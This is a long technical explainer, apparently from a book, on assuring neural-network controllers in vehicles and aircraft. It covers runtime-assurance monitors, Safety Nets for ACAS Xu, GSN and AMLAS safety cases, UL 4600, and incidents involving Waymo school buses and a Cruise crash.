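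## Limiting what the network is trusted with

In *runtime assurance*, engineers add simpler components that can take control away from the network, and verify those components instead. This reduces the need to know how often the network fails. If the vehicle stays safe whatever the network does, the team can retrain the network and keep most of its safety evidence.

### The Simplex pattern

An untrusted controller, such as a neural network, steers the vehicle most of the time, while a monitor keeps checking the vehicle's state or the controller's commands. If either crosses a set threshold, a switch hands control to a trusted fallback, such as a short program that applies the brakes. The fallback can be slower or less comfortable than the network, because it only has to keep the vehicle safe. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces this design to the *Simplex architecture*,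 a term that Seto and colleagues proposed in 1998.

The standards body ASTM turned this pattern into a standard for unmanned aircraft, F3269. The current edition is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It adds an *input manager*, which checks sensor data before the monitor uses them, for instance by testing whether two independent measurements are physically consistent. The untrusted part can be any function not developed under accepted aviation processes. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) uses a learned component as the untrusted part and recommends formal proofs about the surrounding architecture.

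The trusted parts need the assurance level that the function itself requires. In the earlier collision-avoidance example, the monitor, switch and fallback would all have to meet level A, but the network would not. This could get around the level C cap on learned components, but the applicant would have to persuade EASA that the trusted parts contain the effects of the network's errors. ASTM also warns that the architecture may not suit every use.

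ASTM's first worked example of the pattern is automatic ground collision avoidance, which the US Air Force has used on F-16s since 2014. The pilot is in effect the untrusted controller, because a hard turn can make a pilot black out. The monitor keeps predicting whether a fixed recovery manoeuvre, rolling level and pulling up, would still clear the ground, and takes over just before it would be too late. The Air Force credits the system with saving several pilots. The problem suits the pattern unusually well because the ground is stationary and mapped, and one simple manoeuvre avoids it.

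### What engineers have to prove instead

The safety argument now requires that the monitor detect every dangerous departure in time, that the switch point leave enough room to recover, and that the fallback be safe from every state in which it might take over.

A state is *recoverable* if the fallback, taking over in that state, keeps the vehicle safe from then on. Let d be the delay in seconds between a measurement and the fallback's first effect. The monitor must switch to the fallback if any state the vehicle could reach within d seconds, under any network commands, is not recoverable. Engineers can calculate the reachable states from the plant model and the limits of the steering and brakes, without analysing the network.

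Take a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) towards a stopped lorry, with full braking as the fallback. The monitor takes a measurement every 0.1 seconds and needs another 0.1 seconds to calculate, and the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, so the total delay t is 0.5 seconds. At speed v and deceleration a, the car stops within

v × t + v²/(2a).

The latest switch point moves further from the lorry with each additional assumption:

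| Assumption | Latest switch point |
|---|---|
| Immediate braking at 8 m/s² on a dry road | 56 m |
| Plus the delay of 0.5 seconds | 71 m |
| Plus a network that accelerates at 3 m/s² during the delay | 77 m |
| Plus a sensor that may overestimate the distance by 5 m | 82 m |
| Plus a wet road, on which the car brakes at only 5 m/s² | 120 m |

If the makers had chosen 71 metres and the road were wet, the car would hit the lorry at about 66 km/h even if the network did not accelerate. In ASTM's terms, contact with the lorry is a *predefined bound*, and crossing it means the whole runtime-assurance system has failed. The 120-metre distance is the *trigger threshold*, which must be far enough from the bound for the fallback to work.

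A cautious threshold causes unnecessary interventions. Suppose the network brakes gently at 3 m/s² and aims to stop right behind the lorry. This would be safe, but the monitor intervenes 48 metres from the lorry, while the car is still doing 61 km/h, because the network could in theory start accelerating again. The makers can avoid this by training the network to stop at least 8 metres short. They might also measure the road's grip so that the monitor can intervene later on dry roads, but the measurement would then have to be as trustworthy as the monitor.

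The third claim is easy to overlook. Full braking stops the car before the lorry, but it could make the car slide off an icy bend or cause a rear-end collision. Nagarajan and colleagues describe how to look for such gaps. For every operating condition, the designer checks that a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a fallback can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designer must add it or forbid operation in that condition.

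### Correcting the command instead of replacing it

A *barrier filter* adjusts the network's command instead of taking all control away from the network, as a Simplex switch does. It uses a barrier function B, which is positive in safe states, and picks the command closest to the network's that satisfies the barrier condition.

In the earlier lane example, x is the car's distance from the lane centre in metres and B = 1 − x². If u is the speed at which the car moves away from the centre, the condition (with α(B) = B) becomes

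−2xu + (1 − x²) ≥ 0, or u ≤ (1 − x²)/(2x) when x is positive.

Suppose the network commands an outward speed of 0.5 metres per second. Half a metre from the centre, the limit is 0.75 metres per second, so the filter does not change the command. At 0.9 metres, it reduces the command to about 0.11 metres per second, and at 1 metre it allows no outward movement. Commands that steer back towards the centre always pass. The corrections grow gradually, which makes them less disruptive than emergency braking.

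The filter works only if the vehicle can always carry out some command that meets the condition. If a gust pushes the car outwards at 0.3 metres per second and the steering can counteract only 0.2, no such command exists at the 1-metre line. Two barriers can also conflict, for example when avoiding an obstacle would mean leaving the lane. The team therefore has to prove that such a command exists in every allowed state. Henzinger and colleagues point out that earlier work on overriding controllers used barrier functions that nobody had formally verified, so it offered no guarantee of correctness.

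### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another kind of monitor checks whether the network is operating inside its ODD. For ACAS Xu, part of this check takes only a few comparisons, such as testing whether each speed is within the range used in training. Camera images have no such simple limits, so developers use a statistical detector that scores how much an image differs from the training data.

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose one image in 1,000 is outside the ODD, and the detector flags 95% of those but also 1% of normal images. In 100,000 images, it raises 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so more than nine alarms in ten are false. At 30 images per second, there would be a false alarm about every three seconds. The developers could require ten flagged images in a row before raising an alarm, but a car at motorway speed would travel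 10 metres in that time. Some false alarms would also remain, because consecutive images are so alike that the detector tends to make the same mistake on each.

A network may also handle an unfamiliar road correctly and fail on an ordinary one. The unsafe ACAS Xu encounters that Bak and Tran found were all within the networks' intended speed range, so a monitor that checked speeds would not have prevented any of them. A detector for unfamiliar inputs helps show that the system stays within its ODD, but developers need other evidence that the network behaves correctly there.

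### Checking a certificate during operation

The runtime monitor of Henzinger and colleagues checks a barrier function only around the states the vehicle is about to enter. It doesn't need access to the controller, but it does need a model of the vehicle and limits on the commands the controller can give.

Suppose the fail-safe needs h seconds to act and the monitor takes a measurement every ε seconds. Each check then has to cover the next 2ε + h seconds, because the calculation takes one interval, its result has to last another interval until the next result is ready, and the fail-safe needs h seconds after that.

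The team tested the monitor on a simulated satellite approaching another, with six state variables and a new command every 0.1 seconds. For one barrier network, with eight layers of 16 nodes, a conventional verifier did not reach an answer in two hours. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average to predict up to 20 seconds ahead. On a larger barrier network that the verifier had shown to be invalid, the monitor raised a warning in 5 of 323 simulated flights when predicting 4 seconds ahead and in 181 when predicting 20 seconds ahead. Many of the extra warnings were probably about states that the satellite would never have entered, because a longer prediction covers more possibilities.

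The guarantee requires every check to finish on time, which the average check time cannot establish. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that checks may take longer when the vehicle is near the edge of the certified region, where there is least time to react, and that the fail-safe may then act too late.

### Functions without a safe fallback

Some functions have no simple manoeuvre to fall back on. A landing aircraft can usually abandon the approach and climb away, but not once it has slowed down on a short runway. Perception also lacks a simple fallback, because a trusted program that could reliably recognise pedestrians would make the network unnecessary. The monitor in the braking example also has to detect the lorry. If it relies on the same camera network as the controller, both can miss the lorry, and changing the switch point will not help. An independent radar could detect the lorry,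 but it may be less reliable at detecting a child at the roadside.

Collision avoidance has the same difficulty. It is already a last resort, and when the system calls for a turn, flying straight on may cause the collision. ACAS Xu's designers do, however, have a trusted source of advisories, the lookup table, but it is too large for older avionics.

### Safety Nets

A *Safety Net* combines a neural network with the part of the lookup table that the network gets wrong. Developers train the network on the full table, compare the two, and store the correct advisory wherever they disagree. In flight, the system searches the stored entries first and runs the network only if it finds no match. The system can be correct even with a poor network, but it then needs more stored entries. It doesn't have to predict danger during the flight, because the developers found all the disagreements in advance.

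Damour, De Grancey and colleagues introduced this design in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021). They divided a slice of the ACAS Xu table into 304,000 boxes whose corners are neighbouring points in the table. A box passes if every advisory the network could give inside it matches the table's advisory for at least one corner. The system stores the table's entries for the boxes that fail.

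Checking one network design with DeepPoly took about 15 minutes, and the exact solvers then took 48 to 63 hours to check the boxes DeepPoly left undecided. The slice used one fixed speed for each aircraft. Covering all the speeds in the table would require 121 times as many boxes, which would take at least eight months at the same rate. Newer verifiers are much faster. Damour and colleagues assumed that slower aircraft would usually receive similar advisories, but that assumption needs evidence because most of the unsafe encounters that Bak and Tran published involved a slow ownship.

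Christensen and colleagues tried 120 network designs for their HCAS and VCAS Safety Nets and trained each five times. The best had three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 nodes and used ordinary ReLUs. Training the networks to pick the best advisory, rather than reproduce all the scores, typically cut the number of stored entries by a factor of ten or more.

| System | Networks | Stored entries | Total | Share of points the networks get right |
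|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS (horizontal) | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 4.76 MiB | 99.65% |
| VCAS (vertical) | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 222.83 MiB | 97.77% |

Producing an advisory on a desktop processor took an average of 20 microseconds for HCAS and 46 for VCAS. The full ACAS X systems need only one advisory per second.

Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4,096 MiB or more that a full ACAS X table needs, a reduction of about 860 times for HCAS and 18 times for VCAS. But HCAS and VCAS have much smaller tables of their own. One byte can store an advisory, and a regular grid needs no stored coordinates, so a plain list of the correct advisories would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, in each case less than the system's Safety Net. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce the VCAS Safety Net to about 20 MiB, but storing two advisories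 per byte would reduce the plain list to about 17 MiB. The study shows that the method gives correct answers, but not that it saves memory. It might save memory for the full ACAS Xu, where each network could have to cover about 1.2 billion situations, though Christensen and colleagues expect a Safety Net of that scale to be considerably larger.

### At the grid points and between them

The two studies' guarantees differ for an aircraft whose situation falls between grid points. Christensen and colleagues round the situation to the nearest point, so their check does not establish that the advisory is right for the actual situation.

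The box method covers every situation inside a box without rounding. In 87% of the boxes, the table gives the same advisory at every corner, so a network that passes must give that advisory throughout the box. The guarantee is weaker in the other boxes. For example, if one corner has "weak left" and another has "strong right", a network can pass even if it gives "strong right" next to the "weak left" corner. These boxes lie where the correct advisory changes, which is where mistakes are most likely. Christensen and colleagues leave a guarantee between grid points to future work.

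### Leaving the network out

Boniol and colleagues compressed the ACAS Xu tables with *binary decision diagrams* instead of a neural network. These diagrams apply a series of yes-or-no tests to the inputs and merge branches that lead to the same results. The five diagrams reproduce the advisory for every table entry and take 1.8 to 2.8 MB each, compared with 944 MB for each table. On one small embedded computer, a diagram took 7 microseconds on average and the neural network took 514.

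The diagrams store only the chosen advisory, not the scores behind it. ACAS Xu has to combine the scores for each intruder when there are several, so the diagrams work only for a single intruder. The same limit seems to apply to the Safety Nets of Christensen and colleagues, whose networks also discard the scores. For a single intruder, the diagrams are small, fast and exact, which is a strong argument against using a network at all.

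An exact copy of the table also reproduces anything questionable in it. Boniol and colleagues found that after a "weak left" or "weak right" advisory, the table sometimes gives a strong-turn advisory when the vertical separation is large, which property 7 forbids. Katz and colleagues intended that property for only one network, so the problem may be that the property is too broad, not that the table is wrong.

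### When switching is the hazard

Two controllers that are each safe alone can be dangerous if the system keeps switching between them. Suppose two numbers, x and y, measure how far a vehicle is from where it should be. At each step, controller A changes (x, y) to (2y, 0) and controller B changes it to (0, 2x). Used alone, either controller brings both numbers to zero within two steps. But if they take turns, starting with B at (1, 0), the error goes to (0, 2), then (4, 0), then (0, 8), doubling at every step.

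A monitor can cause repeated switching between the network and the fallback if it returns control as soon as the vehicle is back inside the threshold, because the network may immediately cross it again. One remedy is a stricter condition for returning control. In the braking example, the fallback might take over when the gap falls to 120 metres and return control only when it is at least 150. Another remedy is never to return control, as with Henzinger and colleagues' monitor, which never withdraws a warning. That prevents repeated switching, but a single false alarm could leave a car stopped in a motorway lane.

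### Multiplying failure rates

Suppose a controller fails dangerously at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, and its monitor misses one dangerous failure in 1,000. Multiplying the two gives 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is aviation's target for a hazardous failure condition. The multiplication is valid only if whatever makes the controller fail does not also make the monitor more likely to miss the failure.

Suppose instead that low sun sometimes blinds a camera that both of them use. The controller fails, and the monitor always misses it. The result depends on the share of the controller's failures that have this cause:

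| Share of failures with the shared cause | Failures the monitor misses | Undetected failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 10⁻⁷ |
| 1% | 1.1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10% | 10.1% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| All | 100% | 10⁻⁴ |

If one failure in 100 has a shared cause, the combined system fails 11 times as often as multiplying the separate failure rates suggests. That cause could be a shared processor, the same gap in two sets of training images, or a mistaken requirement that both teams followed. Separate sensors and separate teams reduce the risk but, as in the Knight and Leveson experiment, do not remove it.

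Measuring the monitor's miss rate directly is slow. By the zero-failure rule, the monitor would have to catch 3,000 real controller failures in a row before the team could claim a miss rate below one in 1,000. At 10⁻⁴ failures per hour, collecting that many would take 30 million hours. The team can create artificial failures instead, but it then has to show that they are as hard to detect as the real ones.

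If engineers have proved that a Simplex monitor works for every command the network could give, the network's failure rate no longer matters, and they don't need to multiply by it. But the proof assumes that the monitor receives correct measurements, so the monitor can still fail if its camera is blinded. The safety argument therefore depends as much on an independent, trustworthy sensor as on the proof.

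## Building the safety case and keeping it valid

A proof about a network, a report on road tests and the design of a monitor support different claims, and no formula combines them. Developers connect them in a safety case, where they use the evidence to argue that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. A reviewer can then accept the argument or identify the step that fails.

### Goal Structuring Notation

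Safety cases can run to hundreds of pages, so many developers also draw the argument as a diagram. One of the most widely used notations, according to *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026), is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which came from the University of York in the early 1990s. It has six main elements, shown here with examples for the landing-gear horn:

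| Element | Shape | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | The horn warns pilots who are about to land with the gear up |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How smaller claims support a larger one | Argue separately about the altitude signal, the software and the loudspeaker |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence | Software test report 14 |
| Context | Rounded box | Information that fixes what a claim means | "Altitude" means height above the ground |
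| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement the argument relies on without evidence | The altimeter is accurate to 10 feet |
| Justification | Oval marked J | Why the author considers a claim or strategy acceptable | These three parts are the only ones between sensor and pilot |

Arrows run from each claim to whatever supports it. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) forbids loops of arrows, since a claim in a loop would support itself. An assumption applies to the whole argument below the point where it is attached, but a justification applies only to one element. A small diamond marks a claim that nobody has supported yet.

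Someone who draws two sub-claims under a claim is asserting that if both are true, the claim above them is true as well. A reviewer therefore has to check both whether the sub-claims are true and whether together they are enough to establish the claim. The horn's signal, software and loudspeaker may all work, but the top claim is false if the cockpit is too noisy for the pilots to hear the horn. The working group warns that using GSN does not establish the truth of an argument.

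### AMLAS, stage by stage

Developers of learned components can start from argument templates. Paterson, Hawkins and other researchers at York created AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a six-stage process with a GSN template for each stage. The table follows their 2025 paper, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*.

| Stage | What the developer must argue | Main evidence | What remains open |
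|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The component meets the safety requirements that the system gives it | Descriptions of the system, its environment and the component's role | Whether the system's safety analysis found the right requirements |
| 2. Requirements | The measurable requirements keep the intent of the original ones | Expert review, or simulation of a system that meets them | How to choose a precise pass mark |
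| 3. Data | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | A log of how the team collected and changed the data, and checks of the result | How much data safety requires |
| 4. Learning | The type of model, its settings and the training process are suitable | A log with the reason for each decision, and internal test results | Which trade-off between kinds of error is acceptable |
| 5. Verification | The model meets its requirements on inputs that the developers did not use | Independent tests and, where possible, proofs | How to prove enough about large networks |
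| 6. Deployment | The component still meets its requirements inside the real system | Checks of the hardware and software, integration tests and monitoring plans | How to detect that earlier evidence no longer applies |

Hawkins's stop-sign example for ISO/PAS 8800 goes through much the same steps. AMLAS adds an explicit argument at every stage. A developer who cites a proof must also argue that the formal property captures the intent of the safety requirement, and that the model in the proof represents the actual network and its surroundings. For ACAS Xu, the first argument would have had to address property 3, which allows a turn in the wrong direction.

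Paterson and colleagues want the stage 5 test data to over-represent difficult cases. This is a good way to find faults, but it does not give the failure rate on the road, and the template does not resolve this problem. A team that wants to claim an operational failure rate needs a second test set that matches real driving, or a reliable figure for how common each condition is.

AMLAS covers only the learned component, so developers need other guidance for the rest of the vehicle. It is designed for networks trained offline by supervised learning, although one team applied it to a reinforcement-learning system that recommends doses for patients with sepsis. Other teams have used it for pedestrian emergency braking and wildfire alerts. These applications show that engineers can follow the process, but they can't show that it prevents accidents. Paterson and colleagues describe their evaluation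 as still under way.

### UL 4600

AMLAS is a method for building one part of a safety case. The US standard UL 4600 gives criteria for judging the case for a whole autonomous vehicle. Its third edition added self-driving trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

Much of the standard consists of prompts, topics that the safety case should address or explain leaving out. They include sensor faults, maintenance, supply chains and foreseeable misuse. The prompts make it harder to forget a hazard, but the publisher's scope statement, in *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, describes them as non-exhaustive and the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient. The standard also sets no pass mark for safety and no benchmark for road tests, as The Robot Report noted of the first edition. Two companies could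 therefore both conform while accepting very different crash rates.

An independent assessor must audit the case, mainly for completeness and traceability. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by one of the standard's main contributors, the assessor can work for the same company as the developers. The development team uses its own expertise to judge the argument's technical merits in a self-assessment. The company does not have to show the case to outsiders, and the assessment report describes how far the case conforms without disclosing its contents. Outsiders can therefore check little about a public statement of conformity.

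### A fragment for an ACAS Xu controller

Suppose a developer wants to argue that networks like those for ACAS Xu are safe on one type of unmanned aircraft. The top claim is that the horizontal collision-avoidance function is acceptably safe in its ODD. Context boxes identify the aircraft and the exact weights, and define "acceptably safe" as a wrong turn causing a collision in fewer than one encounter in 10,000, the limit from the earlier calculation. Five sub-claims support it:

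| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specification: the lookup table gives a safe advisory throughout the ODD | Simulated encounters and expert review of the table | The simulated encounters resemble real ones |
| Network: the networks always give an advisory that the table allows | Proofs for every box of the table, with checked certificates | The boxes cover the whole ODD |
| Code: the installed program gives the same advisories as the networks | A margin for rounding errors and tests on the target processor | Nobody changes the compiler or processor |
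| Closed loop: an aircraft that follows the advisories avoids near collisions | A reachability proof | The aircraft can turn at 3 degrees per second, and sensing errors stay within their limits |
| Monitoring: the operator learns when a condition of the argument stops being true | Tests of the monitors and of the reporting process | The monitors do not share a fault with the controller |

Nobody could complete this argument for the early-prototype networks over their full speed range, because Bak and Tran found encounters that refute the closed-loop claim. But suppose the developer has retrained the networks and completed the proof for ownship speeds up to 600 feet per second.

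An operator then fits a heavy camera, and the autopilot limits the bank angle to 30 degrees. At 600 feet per second, a turn at 3 degrees per second needs a bank of 44 degrees. At 30 degrees, the aircraft turns at only about 1.8 degrees per second. In a seven-second turn, it moves sideways about 450 feet instead of 760, and 450 feet is less than the 500 feet that defines a near collision.

The proofs about the network are still correct, and the code still matches the network. But the closed-loop claim is no longer supported, so neither is the top claim. The specification claim may also be unsupported, because the people who calculated and tested the table probably assumed the same turn rates. In the table above, that assumption appears only beside the closed loop. The developer should have attached it higher up, where it would apply to both branches and a reviewer would see how much depends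 on it.

Small doubts about individual sub-claims also add up. If an assessor is 95% confident in each of the five and the doubts are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The assessor also has to allow for the possibility that the five sub-claims omit something.

### The published argument for a hybrid controller

*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* includes three fragments of a safety case for ACAS Xu's Safety Net design, in which stored table entries replace the network's advisory wherever the network and the table might disagree. The complete case has about 120 elements.

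In one fragment of the safety case, the lookup table defines correct behaviour, so the network and the stored entries must both agree with it and the switch must choose correctly between them. This fragment breaks down the functional requirements in detail but leaves the performance requirements undeveloped. The claim in another fragment is that the designers have found every situation in which the network is unreliable and that the switch handles each one.

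The third fragment includes a doubt about its own conclusion: agreement with a standardised table may not be enough to show that the system is right. The researchers respond with simulations that compare the hybrid controller's behaviour with the table's. These could expose a mistake in the switch or the proofs, but they are much less likely to expose a hazard in the table, because the hazard would affect both controllers in the same way.

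Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022), in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, then fitted the argument to the objectives that the SAE and EUROCAE committee, G-34/WG-114, was drafting. Some of them belonged to the committee, but they describe the paper as their own free interpretation and warn that the final standard may require changes. The argument therefore does not have the approval of the committee or a regulator. Christensen and colleagues add that the research teams did not release the software or enough detail to reproduce the design, so although outsiders can criticise the reasoning, they cannot generate the evidence again to check it.

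Pagetti (2022), one of the researchers, described ACAS Xu as the "simplest situation" because the table already contains the right answers. For a network that interprets camera images, the specification branch would need a completely different argument.

### Waymo and Aurora

*Building a Credible Case for Safety*, a 2023 paper by Favarò and colleagues at Waymo, describes how the company organises its safety case. The top claim is the absence of unreasonable risk. The supporting argument covers hazards from the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and its operation as a service. Waymo also assesses the credibility of the case by checking the reasoning from the top down and the evidence from the bottom up. The paper does not include the case itself, so readers cannot see the acceptance limits for a particular release, how close the software came to them, or which tests it failed.

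Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, published more of the structure of its safety case. Its 2021 framework divides the claim that its vehicles are acceptably safe on public roads into five parts. The vehicles must be proficient in normal driving, fail-safe when something breaks, continuously improving, and resilient to misuse and attack, and the company itself must be trustworthy. The framework breaks each part into narrower claims, so critics can look for missing ones. It does not include the test results and analyses that would support the narrowest claims, and most of the dispute about a real truck would be over that evidence.

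Neither publication includes an outside assessor's report on the underlying evidence. Trade secrets and security are among the reasons to withhold some of that evidence from the public, but a regulator or an assessor bound by confidentiality could still read it. The new UN rules require an approval authority to do so.

Even a completed safety case may not satisfy everyone who relies on it. Aurora declared its safety case complete, then began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of PACCAR, the truck's manufacturer, which was concerned about prototype parts in the truck. Aurora maintained that its safety case did not depend on the observer.

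### Why safety cases can mislead

In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a careful one would have identified the danger of fuel leaking near a hot air duct. The people who prepared the case assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the work as paperwork. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, left about 40% of the hazards open and did not make that clear to its customer. Haddon-Cave also criticised QinetiQ, the independent adviser, for failing to check the work properly.

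Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that the problem lies partly in the method, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice supporting evidence and explain away the rest (*confirmation bias*). She wants engineers to look for ways the system could be unsafe, as they do in traditional hazard analysis. She also points out that there is little evidence that safety cases make systems safer. Such evidence is hard to gather because serious accidents are too rare for a useful comparison of similar projects with and without safety cases.

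One reply is to write the doubts into the argument. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby propose this in *Assurance 2.0*, which they introduced in 2020. They call a reason why the argument might be wrong a *defeater*, and the case is complete only when no credible defeater remains that could change the decision. For ACAS Xu, defeaters could attack different parts of the argument:

- *The claim.* Bak and Tran's encounters show that the early-prototype networks can cause a near collision.
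- *The evidence.* The verifier has reported false proofs on other problems.
- *The reasoning.* A proof about exact arithmetic may not hold for the installed program.

The developer has to respond to a doubt about the safety case by changing the system, narrowing the claim or showing why the doubt does not apply. The 2021 edition of the GSN standard added symbols for such challenges, and the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group recommends using them to review an argument. In slides on ISO/PAS 8800, Joyce and colleagues also list "What doubts do I have?" as a basic step in building a case.

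A team can still fill its diagram with doubts that are easy to answer. Independent assessors help if someone rewards them for finding faults and gives them the time and data to do it. The Nimrod adviser was formally independent, but that was not enough. If a safety case for a new kind of controller passes review with no claims changed and no tests added, the assessors probably did not look hard.

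Another reply is to keep testing the argument after release with *safety performance indicators*. Each indicator sets a limit on a measurement tied to one claim in the case. If the measurement crosses the limit, the claim may be false, even if nobody was hurt. UL 4600 includes this approach, and *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) recommends it for auditing. On the aircraft with the heavy camera, an indicator could compare the measured turn rate with the 3 degrees per second in the proof, which would expose the false assumption within the first few advisories.

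This weakens Leveson's criticism but does not remove it. An explicit argument gives critics definite claims to challenge, which a pile of test reports does not. It works only if the developer lets competent critics see the argument and can accept being shown that it is wrong. That is hard for a company that has already announced a launch date.

### What an update does to the argument

Even when developers freeze a network's weights, the product changes whenever they install a new version. Joyce and colleagues expect the time between such updates to fall from years to months or even weeks. The structure of the safety case helps engineers identify which evidence to replace.

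| Change | Evidence that may still hold | Evidence to produce again |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained weights | Specification and plant model | Network proofs, tests, code comparison and closed-loop proof |
| New compiler or processor | Network proofs | Code comparison, running time and integration tests |
| New camera or radar | Hazard assessment, plant model | Data relevance, limits on sensing error, perception tests and monitor tests |
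| Heavier vehicle or different brakes | Network proofs and code comparison | Plant model, closed-loop proof and the fallback's switch points |
| Wider ODD | Results for the original conditions | Hazard assessment, specification, data and proofs for the new conditions |

Engineers do not always have to start a proof again from nothing. A verifier's search for the old network produces a list of cases, and the same division often works for a slightly different network. Take the earlier example y = ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1), with s between 0 and 2, where splitting at s = 1 proved that y never exceeds 1.5. Suppose retraining changes the function to

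y = 1.1 × ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1).

The verifier can reuse the split instead of searching for it again, and redo only the arithmetic. If s ≤ 1, then y = 1.1s, which is at most 1.1. If s ≥ 1, then y = 0.1s + 1, which is at most 1.2. The property still holds in both cases. In 2023, Ugare and colleagues reported that IVAN, a tool they built on this idea, checked updated ACAS Xu networks 3.8 times as fast, on average, as verifying them from scratch.

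A margin like the one for rounding errors can save even more work. If the old proof showed that the best turn always beats "clear of conflict" by at least 0.5, and the team proves that retraining changed no score in that region by more than 0.2, the new network must also advise a turn.

If engineers have proved that every action in a certain set is safe, they need only show that the new network's actions stay within that set, and the proof about the vehicle's motion still applies. With a Simplex monitor that keeps the vehicle safe whatever the network commands, they don't need even that check. Developers who expect frequent updates therefore have a strong reason to build their safety case in one of these ways.

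### When the world changes instead

The evidence in a safety case can go out of date even when the network's weights are frozen, because the world can change in ways that no longer match the training data or the case's assumptions. For example, cities introduce new road signs, and drones begin flying in airspace that used to be empty.

Besides monitors that act during operation, Paterson and colleagues call for *offline monitoring*, which checks whether the requirements themselves are still right. In their example, clinical use of a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer revealed a hazard missing from the original analysis. The system could correctly detect a cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. A monitor that only counted correct and incorrect diagnoses would have counted this as a correct diagnosis.

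Operators can detect drift before an accident by counting encounters. The limit of one wrong-turn collision in 10,000 encounters assumed one encounter per 100,000 flight hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours each a year would average about 7.5 encounters every three months, and would have only about a 1% chance of recording 15 or more. If encounters have become twice as common, the acceptable rate of wrong-turn collisions falls to one in 20,000 encounters, even if the networks haven't changed.

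### Stopped school buses

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around such a bus. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Austin's school district, whose buses carry cameras, then reported 19 similar cases since the start of the school year.

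Waymo updated its software by mid-November and filed a recall in December for 3,067 vehicles. A recall for a fault like this is a formal report of a safety defect and its remedy, which the company can install remotely. But the Austin district recorded more violations after the update, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened its own investigation.

The claim that the car responds correctly to stopped school buses failed, and so did the later claim that the update had fixed the problem. According to the NTSB's preliminary account of one encounter in January, the car sent a remote worker a question about whether the bus's signals were active, and the worker wrongly answered no. A safety case that considered only the network would have missed this error, because the function also included the remote worker, the question on the screen and the camera view.

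Waymo's low crash rate could not show whether its cars stopped properly for school buses, because a car can pass many buses illegally before a child steps out. A better indicator would be the share of encounters with stopped buses in which the car drives past. By the zero-failure rule, Waymo would need about 3,000 correct encounters in a row to claim with 95% confidence that the updated car fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000, so a few successful demonstrations in a car park would be far too few. The public evidence came from a passer-by and from cameras on the buses, so a company's monitoring plan should include a quick way to receive and act on such reports.

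### A fallback that caused the injury

The other case involves Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The Cruise car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Engineers at the consultancy Exponent later found that the Cruise car's software had mistaken the collision for a side impact.

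Pulling over was supposed to make the situation safer by clearing the road. This relied on the unstated assumption that the car had correctly identified and located the person or object it had hit. When that assumption was false, pulling over was itself dangerous. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay where they were after such a crash.

Cruise also did not clearly tell regulators that its car had dragged the pedestrian, and California suspended its driverless permits about three weeks after the crash. The company later admitted submitting a false report to NHTSA. Monitoring in service depends on the company's honesty as much as on good sensors, so Aurora's framework is right to treat the developer's trustworthiness as part of the safety argument.

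### Questions for an assessor

- Does the top claim name the vehicle, the software version, the ODD and a measurable meaning of "acceptably safe"?
- Could every sub-claim be true and the vehicle still be dangerous? Ask someone who did not write the case to describe how.
- Which assumptions support more than one branch, and who has checked them on the actual vehicle?
- Does each proof establish the property that the claim needs, or only one with a similar name?
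- Do the test data match real operation, or do they over-represent difficult cases? Which of the two does the claim require?
- Which tests failed, and what did the team change as a result?
- What is the most serious doubt that anyone raised, and would the answer convince that person?
- Who reviewed the raw evidence, who pays them, and can they stop a release?
- Which people does the function depend on, including remote workers and maintenance staff, and what happens when they make a mistake?
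- For each important claim, which measurement in service would show that it is false, and would it do so before anyone was hurt?
- What evidence did the latest version inherit from earlier ones, and why does it still apply?
- Who can restrict or ground the fleet, how quickly, and on what evidence?
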